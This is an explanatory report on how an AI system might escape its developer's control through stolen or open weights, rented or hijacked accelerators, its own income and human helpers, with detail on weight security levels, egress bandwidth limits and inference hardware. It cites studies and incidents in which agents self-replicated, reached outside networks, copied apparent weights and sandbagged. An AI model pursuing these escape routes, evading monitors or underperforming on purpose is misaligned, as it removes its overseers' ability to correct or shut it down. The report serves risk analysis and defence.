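# AI Escape Through Cloud Infrastructure: Four Kinds of Independence and What Each Would Require

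## What would it mean for an AI system to become independent?

AI escape covers scenarios in which an AI system keeps operating without the consent of the people responsible for it. At present, those people control it in several ways. A company keeps the trained model on its own storage, owns or rents the computers that run it, pays the bills, and can close any customer's account. In an escape, some of these controls would have failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Escape would be one form of this. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough, given how bad they could be, to deserve attention. They disagree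 partly about facts and partly because "escape" can mean a copied file, a program with its own money, or a model that its makers cannot withdraw.

### A file, and the machine that runs it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, and afterwards they are stored on disk in files like any other data. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone may download, at about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. The files can't send messages or make plans unless a computer loads the weights into memory and calculates with them.

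That calculation is called inference. Software turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through billions of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next fragment of text. It adds that fragment to the end and repeats the process. Ordinary processors are slow at this, so operators use accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Air and colleagues ran the 119-gigabyte model on two high-end GPUs, which rent for five to eight dollars an hour, and its smaller relatives on one GPU at one to two dollars an hour. The most capable models may need far more hardware. Cloud providers rent out such machines in their data centres over the internet. If a customer stops paying or the provider closes the account, the customer loses the machine and inference stops.

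Inference alone produces only text. To let a model carry out tasks, developers put it in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions (many papers call this "scaffolding"). The harness sends the model a task, and the model replies with a command, such as to open a web page or run a program. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record so far and sends the longer record back to the model, which can then issue another command. The model and harness together make up an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can make plans, adapt over many steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

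An agent's model and harness can run on different computers, and in commercial products they often do. The harness is a small program that can run on almost any computer. The model usually stays on its developer's accelerators, and the harness reaches it through a paid API, an interface for sending requests over the internet. An agent may therefore appear to be "on" a rented server in Finland while all of its inference happens in a data centre in Texas. If the developer cancels the account, the harness keeps sending requests but gets no responses. For this reason, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. A complete replica requires the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run.

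### Four kinds of independence

Everything a running agent needs is something that somebody can currently withhold. The ways of getting round that fall under four heads.

| Kind of independence | What it consists in | Who ordinarily decides | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the file exists that the developer cannot delete or recall | The developer | Deletion of every such copy |
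| Machines | Accelerators outside the developer's control run the copy | The developer and its cloud provider | The hardware's owner switches it off |
| Income | The system controls enough money to cover its running costs | Whoever pays the bills | Earnings fall short, or someone freezes the funds |
| People | Somebody hosts it, pays for it or signs for it | The helpers themselves | The helpers lose interest, or the law reaches them |

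*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides independence differently. Its "self-sovereign" agent works without real-time human oversight, obtains and spends enough to keep running without a fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself between infrastructures so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its behaviour as conditions change. The paper describes four levels of development. A level 1 agent uses tools but depends on a sponsor's accounts and computers. A level 2 agent covers its own costs, a level 3 agent also replicates, and a level 4 agent also adapts.

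The ladder is useful, but its steps need not happen in order, since copies of a model can spread around the world before it has earned any money. The ladder also leaves out human support. A system that survives because someone is fond of it still has a sponsor, so it does not meet the definition, but that distinction would be of little help to a developer trying to take the system offline.

Three cases show that a system can have some of the four kinds of independence without the others. Suppose first that thieves copy a company's model weights onto a drive, then leave the drive in a drawer because they are afraid or lack the hardware to run the model. The company has permanently lost control of the file, but no inference takes place and no agent exists, so there is nothing to switch off. This is a serious theft, and it could become an escape if somebody loads the file onto accelerators,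 but until then it gives only independence of weights.

An agent could write articles for pay, collect the fees in a cryptocurrency wallet and spend them on requests to its developer's API. It would have an income, and perhaps a surplus, but it would not have its own weights. The developer would own the machines that run the model and could cut the agent off by refusing its next payment. Qu and colleagues identify the same weakness at level 2, where whoever shuts down the host disables the agent, whatever its balance. In February 2026, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, somebody posting as Sigil claimed to have built the first AI that "earns its existence" and replicates without a human. A social media post is thin evidence, and even an audited wallet would not show whose accelerators ran the inference.

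In the remaining case, a model becomes independent of its developer without theft or earnings. A developer publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, but later regrets it and withdraws the model from its own service. A user keeps a copy running on a GPU at home. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model that it hosts: monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The copy is therefore independent of its developer in weights, machines and people, although it did nothing to bring this about and may not even be part of an agent. It depends entirely on the user, who can turn it off at any time.

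An agent can also break rules badly without gaining any kind of independence. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentator's 2026 essay, describes an incident in which agents under test at OpenAI reached the open internet and then the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, where someone could have shut them down as a last resort. The essay calls these agents rogue but not sovereign, and allows that a sovereign agent could obey the law.

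### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Researchers had begun to measure some of this before most of these cases were practical. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for the combined abilities to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. They were partly concerned about the reliability of testing, because setting bounds on what a system can do may become much harder once it is capable of ARA. An evaluator tests one model in one harness with a given amount of computing power, and a system that can add to its resources and change its methods need not stay within those conditions.

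The team built four simple agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and set them 12 tasks. The easy ones included finding a password in a file system and looking something up on Wikipedia. The hard ones included building a new agent, making sure the harness would restart after a crash, and setting up GPT-J, an older open model, on a rented server. At least one agent completed each of the four easiest tasks, but none completed any of the other eight. On the GPT-J task, which was the closest to replication, one agent rented a large server and downloaded the relevant code but got no further.

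Many of the failures were crude. Agents repeated the same failing step in a loop, invented results, and blamed their login details when the problem was in the code. Some ended their own process by mistake. In the restart task, one agent wrote a command that would have shut down its own harness if the real harness had been running on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA. They declined to extend that conclusion to the next generation of models, because larger models, better harnesses or further training might change the result. Agents have since exceeded the limits found in that study. By May 2026, Air and colleagues had seen agents set up working copies of an open-weight model, along with its harness, on other machines in a test network.

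The idea spread quickly under several names. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, list METR's ARA alongside OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation". Self-replication is a core ability in all three, but they differ in which other abilities they include, such as acquiring resources or self-improvement. Of the four kinds of independence, ARA covers copies, machines and money, but it does not treat human helpers separately. It also adds adaptation, which is not one of the four. ARA is an ability, so a system may have it for years without using it.

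### Capability, propensity and opportunity

For that reason Bengio and colleagues separate three conditions for loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control (capability). It must tend to use that ability harmfully (propensity). And people must have put it somewhere that gives it the access to succeed, or lets it gain that access (opportunity). The chance of the whole is a product:

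P(capable) × P(tries, given that it is capable) × P(surroundings allow it, given both)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the three terms are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, so their product is one in ten thousand. If a striking test result then raises the first term to 0.9, the product rises to nine in ten thousand. The ability is now close to certain, but the product is still small because the test result affects only one of the three terms.

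Most published tests address either capability or propensity, but not both. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate and excluded runs in which a model refused when they calculated success rates. This is a sensible way to measure capability but would be a poor way to measure propensity, because refusals are part of the evidence for it. They also cite a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Its measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts in the same evaluations. Bengio and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which a model copied files to a new server after the experimenters had presented them as its own weights. This is evidence of what the model would do in that situation, but not of whether it could have obtained its real weights.

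A system's opportunity depends mostly on where people deploy it. Bengio and colleagues divide opportunity into the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, its channels to the outside world and the actions it has permission to take. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure might start new machines, but a customer service chatbot built on the same model could not. Publishing a model's weights changes opportunity more than it changes the other factors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because it runs in more varied and permissive environments and more people can modify it.

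The three conditions are separate in principle but affect one another in practice. A system that is good at breaking into computers can create its own opportunities. Propensity can also distort measurements of capability, since in some experiments models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than it once was.

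*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies across eight properties, treating autonomous replication and self-preservation separately. It found only two studies on replication, with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative". That rating covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and later replication tests have made it out of date. The review also found that no study scored high on whether its results would hold in real deployment, a finding that has aged better. It adds that researchers may be unable to obtain evidence that would hold in deployment responsibly for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of escape would risk an actual escape.

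### Release on purpose and a system's own initiative

Air and colleagues distinguish people who deliberately deploy self-replicating agents from agents that replicate on their own initiative. Bengio and colleagues write that people might release an AI system out of malice, because they believe less human control over AI would be good, or because they are emotionally attached to it, but stress that nobody knows how common any of these motives is. The Hyperdimensional essay describes the writer's meetings with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release self-sustaining agents as a kind of performance art or because they are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. This is one writer's testimony, but a few such people would be enough to start the process.

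"Own initiative" is the harder phrase to define, and it invites talk of machines wanting to be free. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which profiles AI systems outside human control and excludes those under human direction, warns that calling software a "threat actor" risks anthropomorphising it. A system acts on its own initiative when it takes steps toward independence that nobody asked for. As Hyperdimensional points out, this doesn't require consciousness, only a long-running objective that the agent would be less able to achieve if it lost its computing power, money or credentials.

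Which evidence is relevant depends on whether a person released the agent on purpose or it acted on its own initiative. A person who releases an agent on purpose supplies the propensity by writing the goal into its instructions, and can supply much of the opportunity by choosing an open-weight model and paying the first month's rent. The remaining uncertainties are whether the agent is capable enough and whether anyone shuts it down. Replication tests in which researchers instruct the agent therefore closely resemble this case, but they provide much less evidence about a system that nobody has instructed. The two cases can become harder to distinguish over time because, as Qu and colleagues note, an agent that earns enough to cover its costs may keep running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared. They differ most at the start, because a person releasing an open-weight model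 already has the weights, whereas a frontier system acting on its own initiative would first have to extract its weights from its developer or recreate them, as Air and colleagues observe.

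## Could a model obtain a copy of its own weights?

An agent has no special access to the weights that produce its output. The weights are often on a different computer from the agent's harness. To copy them, the agent would have to find and open the weights file as any other user of the company's network would.

Self-exfiltration from a closed developer, meaning one that keeps its weights private, depends on three conditions. The agent must reach a machine or account that can read the weights file, there must be a way to send the file to storage outside the developer's network, and the transfer must finish before anyone notices and stops it. A shop's customer service chatbot fails the first condition because nothing it can reach holds the weights. Agents that write code and run experiments inside the AI company are much closer to the weights. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues)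 found that models could copy weights out of test systems with simple security, but a leading developer's defences are much stronger.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models, Anthropic examined this route for agents working inside the company. The model would copy weights, its own or possibly another model's, to an outside server, set up a harness there and pay for or steal more computing power. Anthropic judged that leaking the weights unnoticed would take considerable planning and knowledge of its systems, and that the first steps would look highly suspicious. It still graded its weight security and monitoring as a "weak" mitigating factor, meaning that they added little to its overall confidence. It relied more on two factors that it graded "moderate": the model's probable lack of any inclination to escape, and the limited harm that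 an escape would do. Some of the monitoring happens after the event, when software reviews records of what agents have done. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unsuitable for actions that can't be undone, and leaked weights are hard to get back.

### The same locks for people and programs

Most defences against self-exfiltration are also defences against human thieves, since a storage system that blocks access to a file blocks burglars, employees and programs alike. In May 2025 Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4, including more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's accompanying report, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. An agent that had taken over one employee's account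 would still need the second approval.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that the measures that protect weights from outsiders also protect against a model exfiltrating itself. Google says that it borrows another framework to grade these measures because nothing more useful exists, and that this framework was not specifically designed for self-exfiltration.

The fit is worst for insiders. The ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" ones, who have such access or can request it. An AI agent with standing permission to work on those systems would be in much the same position as a sophisticated insider. It would be easier to watch in one respect, because a developer can record every command it issues. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic sets a target of January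 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. No weights were stolen, but the incidents show that a network may have a connection to the internet that its owners do not know about.

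### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sets out five security levels (SLs) that provide the standard vocabulary for this subject. According to Irregular's summary of the same name, the work identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a developer at that level should be able to withstand.

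| Level | Attackers that the defences should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

The scale ranks attackers by skill and resources, so a model acting on its own has no fixed place on it. A model that could barely write a working program would not threaten a developer at SL2, but one as skilled as a good criminal group would call for SL3 or higher, and it might start with insider access. As a model gets better at hacking, its developer needs a higher security level to contain it.

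A level is also a judgement about likely outcomes, so it is hard to check from outside. RAND lists concrete measures in its report but describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and Google says it follows the goals behind the levels rather than the lists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to make the top level more definite by setting requirements for data centres that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers.

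### What developers say they meet

No leading developer publishes a certified RAND level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, said the labs' actual level "is not publicly stated anywhere" and gave only a personal estimate.

Anthropic's test for ASL-3 is whether the company is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target. The test excludes states that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups of comparable ability. This is roughly RAND's SL3 without protection against the best-placed insiders. When Anthropic published the ASL-3 report, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

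Anthropic's plans for security beyond ASL-3 have become more conditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but says Anthropic cannot promise to do so alone. The company argues that if it paused to build defences while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also dropped an earlier commitment to pause if it could not put the required measures in place, but did not lower any existing protection.

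The October roadmap gives a better idea of how far the work has got. Anthropic has built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security to measure how much the security would slow its staff down, but it did not give physical security the same attention. It plans to run some inference in isolated environments soon. In May, however, it wrote that it doubted whether isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It aims to harden its internal systems broadly by July 2027. The company removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but means outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

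Google bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. For models that could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 once a model can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. Google thinks every frontier developer should adopt at least these levels, and says its own security may commonly exceed them. Around the time of RAND's first findings in 2023, OpenAI told VentureBeat that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models only through an API, so that the weights stayed under its control.

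An API lets people use a model without giving them its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used several Anthropic models without authorisation, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of discovering it. Nobody had taken any weights, so the contractors could no longer run the models once the key stopped working.

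### Limits on outbound traffic

One of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls relies on the large size of model weights. Egress bandwidth controls limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. If an unusual volume of traffic suggests that somebody is copying a model, security systems can block it.

The time a transfer takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it takes 8,000 seconds to send, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

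Developers of closed models seldom publish the size of their weight files, but open-weight models give an idea of the range. The Qwen model that Air and colleagues used in their replication tests is about 119 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site.

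| Size of file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 11 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 5.6 terabytes | 12 hours | 17 months |

On the faster connection, a thief could finish before anyone had looked into the first alert. On the slower one, the thief could take only about 10.8 gigabytes a day. If the security team took a week to notice, it would have lost less than 8% of a one-terabyte file, which is not enough to run the model. The limit gives the team more time to detect the theft, so it helps only if monitoring catches the theft in time.

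A low limit on outbound data is practical because language models ordinarily produce text, which is tiny compared with their weights. A page is a few thousand bytes, so a terabyte holds several hundred million pages. Limits are harder to apply to research, which involves moving large amounts of data. Anthropic says that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

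Anthropic has not published the speed it allows, so these figures only illustrate the principle. In 2025 it called the controls "preliminary", but expected them eventually to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. It also thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop a person from walking out with the weights on a drive. An agent would need a human accomplice to do that, so this gap matters more for theft than for self-exfiltration. The limit also doesn't cover copies on other companies' machines, which is why the ASL-3 standard requires partners that host Anthropic's models to have equivalent controls. It also does little to protect research know-how. In a later report, RAND extends its levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques behind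 AI progress, and finds them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. With enough of that knowledge, somebody could train a comparable model without stealing the weights. This would be very expensive for an escaping agent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, whereas a few are enough to run it.

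### When the weights are already public

An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal the weights, because it can download them like anyone else. The three conditions for self-exfiltration therefore don't apply, and the important factor is how capable the available models are.

As of late 2026, open-weight models are close to the best closed models that the public can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for each major open-weight model as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it grew because no better open-weight model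 followed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which are especially relevant to escape. Across all capabilities, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag. Overall, the lag seems to be between three and ten months, depending on the skill and the test.

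This closeness is the basis of an argument that weight security matters less than it used to. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as a protected one, stealing the protected model puts a thief at most a few months ahead. Google accepts a version of this argument. It says it may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection, because extra security would bring limited benefit.

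The main reply is that the comparison leaves out the strongest models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private systems. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. The best public models also keep improving, and the newsletter Interconnects calls the position of open models "perpetual catch-up". In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that when the model first appeared through Moonshot's API in October, another Artificial Analysis index placed it behind only one closed model, by 55 points to 58. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 points on Raschka's index, 31 more than Kimi.

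Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different dangers. Once an open-weight model is capable enough to run independently, security at closed developers cannot prevent an independent agent from existing, because a person can build one from public parts. Security can still stop a more capable system, or a particular closed model with harmful tendencies, from getting out. It also delays the wider spread of each new ability by roughly the lag between closed and open models. A six-month delay is valuable if people use it to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the next open model will be able to find.

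A model with a copy of its own weights would also need hardware that can run them. Even in compressed form, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer with an ordinary graphics card can handle. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs catch up to the frontier within a year or less.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

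A developer that loses control of a model's weights, or regrets publishing them, would have to delete every copy to reverse the mistake. Deleting a known copy takes seconds, but showing that no others exist is hard. Barnett, whose paper argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Developers usually train a frontier model with many copies of its weights on different chips, and save numerous intermediate versions, called checkpoints. An inspector who arrived afterwards would have to account for all of them. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone with physical control of the hardware might still extract the weights without leaving an entry. The developer is in the best position to do this, and may have a strong motive if the model is valuable. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, so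 a spare copy would fit on a portable drive. The few GPUs needed to run it are much easier to overlook than a training cluster.

Barnett considers a government trying to convince a rival state that it has destroyed a dangerous model. A company retiring an ordinary product does not need such strong proof to be reasonably sure what remains in its own storage. After a suspected leak, however, the company is in nearly the same position as the rival state. Even if it found and deleted one stolen copy, it would not know whether the thief, or an agent, had made another.

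Checking what computers run doesn't solve this either. Anthropic has built a prototype that verifies whether the output of its own inference systems comes from a specific set of weights. This can expose a substituted model on a machine under inspection, but it can't detect a file on a machine that nobody knows to inspect. Barnett therefore recommends monitoring the developer's inference and watching continuously for leaks once a catastrophically dangerous model has been created, but concedes that the weights might have leaked before the surveillance began. If only a small group had received them, the authorities might still stop them spreading further, though it would be extremely difficult to confirm that no member had passed on a copy. If the weights are released publicly, thousands of people may download them before anyone decides to withdraw them.

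## Could the copy run on machines its developer does not control?

Few computers can run a copy of a large model at a useful speed, because the whole model has to fit in memory that the processor can read quickly. One good accelerator is enough for many open-weight models, but the largest need a server with eight or more.

### How much memory a model needs

A single multiplication gives a good first estimate:

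memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish weights at two bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Rounding each parameter to one byte or half a byte shrinks the file but reduces the model's quality somewhat. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's widely used H100. A model with a trillion parameters needs a terabyte at one byte per parameter, or at least 13 of those accelerators.

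| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Fewest 80-gigabyte accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 2 | 54 gigabytes | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | about 1 | 119 gigabytes | 2 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 | 1 terabyte | 13 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed | 0.5 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, uncompressed | 2 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |

The accelerator also has to store intermediate results, which take up more memory as the text gets longer, and an agent's record of commands and results can get very long. The 27-billion-parameter model leaves 26 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte chip. Thirteen such chips holding the trillion-parameter model would have only 40 gigabytes free in total, so an operator would more likely use two servers of eight chips each. Some newer accelerators hold 192 gigabytes or more, and one server with eight of those would be enough.

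Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. The "A10B" in the Qwen model's name means that it uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters to produce each token, the fragment of text that a model predicts in one step. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

Ordinary computers can also run models, but slowly. If a model uses all its weights for every token, the processor has to read all of them each time it produces one. A data-centre accelerator reads about 3 terabytes a second from its own memory, so it can read 54 gigabytes of weights in 18 milliseconds and could produce about 55 tokens a second. A desktop computer that reads its main memory at 80 gigabytes a second would take about 0.7 seconds per token. Reading the weights from a disk at 5 gigabytes a second would take 11 seconds per token,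 which is too slow for almost anything an agent might do. Whether a machine meets the hardware condition therefore depends on how much work the copy has to do.

### Why a model runs slowly over long distances

Operators routinely split large models over several accelerators. This works well inside a data centre, where the chips are close together and special links carry signals between them in millionths of a second. Over the ordinary internet, signals take tens of milliseconds, and the delay recurs for every token the model generates.

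A model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In the simplest kind of split, every machine holds a block of consecutive layers. The first machine does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the second, and so on down the chain. The last machine produces the token and sends it back to the first, which cannot start on the next token until then. This sets a minimum:

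time per token ≥ number of machines × delay per link

Running the trillion-parameter model on home computers with 24-gigabyte graphics cards would take 42 computers. Linked in a chain with a delay of 30 milliseconds per link, they would need at least 1.26 seconds for each token, even if the calculations took no time. A task of 100,000 tokens would take about 35 hours, compared with 33 minutes in a data centre at 50 tokens a second. Faster broadband would barely help, since the messages are small and most of the delay is travel time. The chain could work on several conversations at once, which would increase its total output but not speed up any single conversation.

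Splitting each layer across machines is slower than giving each machine whole layers, because the machines have to exchange partial results at every layer, often twice. With two exchanges per layer, a 60-layer model would need about 120 exchanges per token, which would take 3.6 seconds at the same delay.

Long chains are also fragile. If each of the 42 computers were online 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 42 would be online at once only about 66% of the time.

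These figures are illustrative, but they indicate that a large model needs accelerators with fast links between them. Those are mostly in data centres, so the popular picture of a powerful AI spread across millions of household devices is misleading. A complete copy of a small model, however, fits on one machine and can run almost anywhere. As small models improve, the hardware condition gets easier to meet for any given level of ability.

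### Who owns the accelerators

Most suitable hardware belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips. If both estimates are for about the same date, owners outside the five companies had the equivalent of more than 4 million. Epoch AI based the total on financial reports and analysts' estimates, and the total must have grown since.

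The remaining 29% includes the holdings of smaller cloud companies, AI developers and governments, some of which have very large data centres of their own, so it does not measure how many accelerators are outside large data centres. Epoch AI counts only data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, so its figures leave out the graphics cards in people's homes. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Most are in the United States, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast, and smuggled chips may not appear in any formal record.

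This concentration would help anyone trying to contain an escaped model, because a handful of companies could act across most of the world's computing capacity. But it doesn't make machines scarce for somebody who needs only a few. One ten-thousandth of 15 million H100-equivalents is 1,500, enough to run about 90 copies of a trillion-parameter model on 16 H100s each.

Outsiders can rent much of the AI hardware that a few large companies own. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its capacity among its AI laboratory, its other internal work and outside cloud customers. Epoch AI also finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. Because a chip's owner is not always its user, Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who uses the chips, which it launched in September with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

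Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to use the cloud instead, so that the chips stay in large data centres that are easy to find. This would help contain an escaped copy because fewer chips would be in places where nobody could switch them off. But more chips would be available to rent remotely, so containment would also depend heavily on how well cloud providers knew their customers.

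### Rented, hijacked and lent machines

Public discussions of escape cover three sources of machines: capacity rented from a cloud provider, computers taken over without their owners' permission, and capacity that people lend willingly.

Renting requires an account in somebody's name, a payment that the provider accepts, and an available machine of the right size. GPUs that can run the Qwen model rent for a few dollars an hour, so a small copy needs only a modest budget. However, the provider can turn down the customer, a bank or card company can turn down the payment, and a government can order either of them to do so. Even after accepting a customer, the provider can stop the machine remotely at any time.

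Taking over a computer avoids the need to persuade a provider, but the computer still has to meet the memory condition. Most of the machines in large criminal networks, such as home routers, cameras and office computers, have no accelerator capable of running a large model. A network of 100,000 hijacked cameras could flood a website with traffic but would be almost useless for inference. Servers with good accelerators are much rarer, and their owners have paid a great deal for them and want to use them. Constant inference takes up memory, draws hundreds of watts per chip and slows down other work, which gives the owner several chances to notice. An owner who notices can disconnect the machine without anyone else's consent. If the owner is renting it from a cloud provider, the provider can disconnect it too. Agents have set up copies on other machines in test networks, but the experimenters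 chose which machines those networks contained.

A willing person could run the copy on a home computer or rent a server for it. A home computer needs no provider's approval, and a server provider's records will correctly name the helper as the customer. The helper must have suitable hardware or be able to pay for it, and must stay willing. The helper can shut the copy down at any time, and so can an employer or university that owns the machine. Otherwise, stopping the copy would take a legal order or a cut in the power or internet connection.

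The three sources of machines therefore differ in who could stop the copy. Companies that rent out machines can refuse service but may see nothing wrong with the customer. The owner of a hijacked machine would almost certainly object but does not yet know about the copy. Someone who lends a machine knows and approves, so there may be no outsider who both knows about the copy and can stop it. But few private individuals own enough hardware for the largest models, and a helper who rents it depends on a cloud provider again.

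### What a cloud provider can check

Cloud providers use checks to make sure they are paid, to share out scarce machines, and to keep criminals off their networks. They did not design these checks for escaped AI systems, but five of them affect whether an unauthorised copy could rent a machine and keep it.

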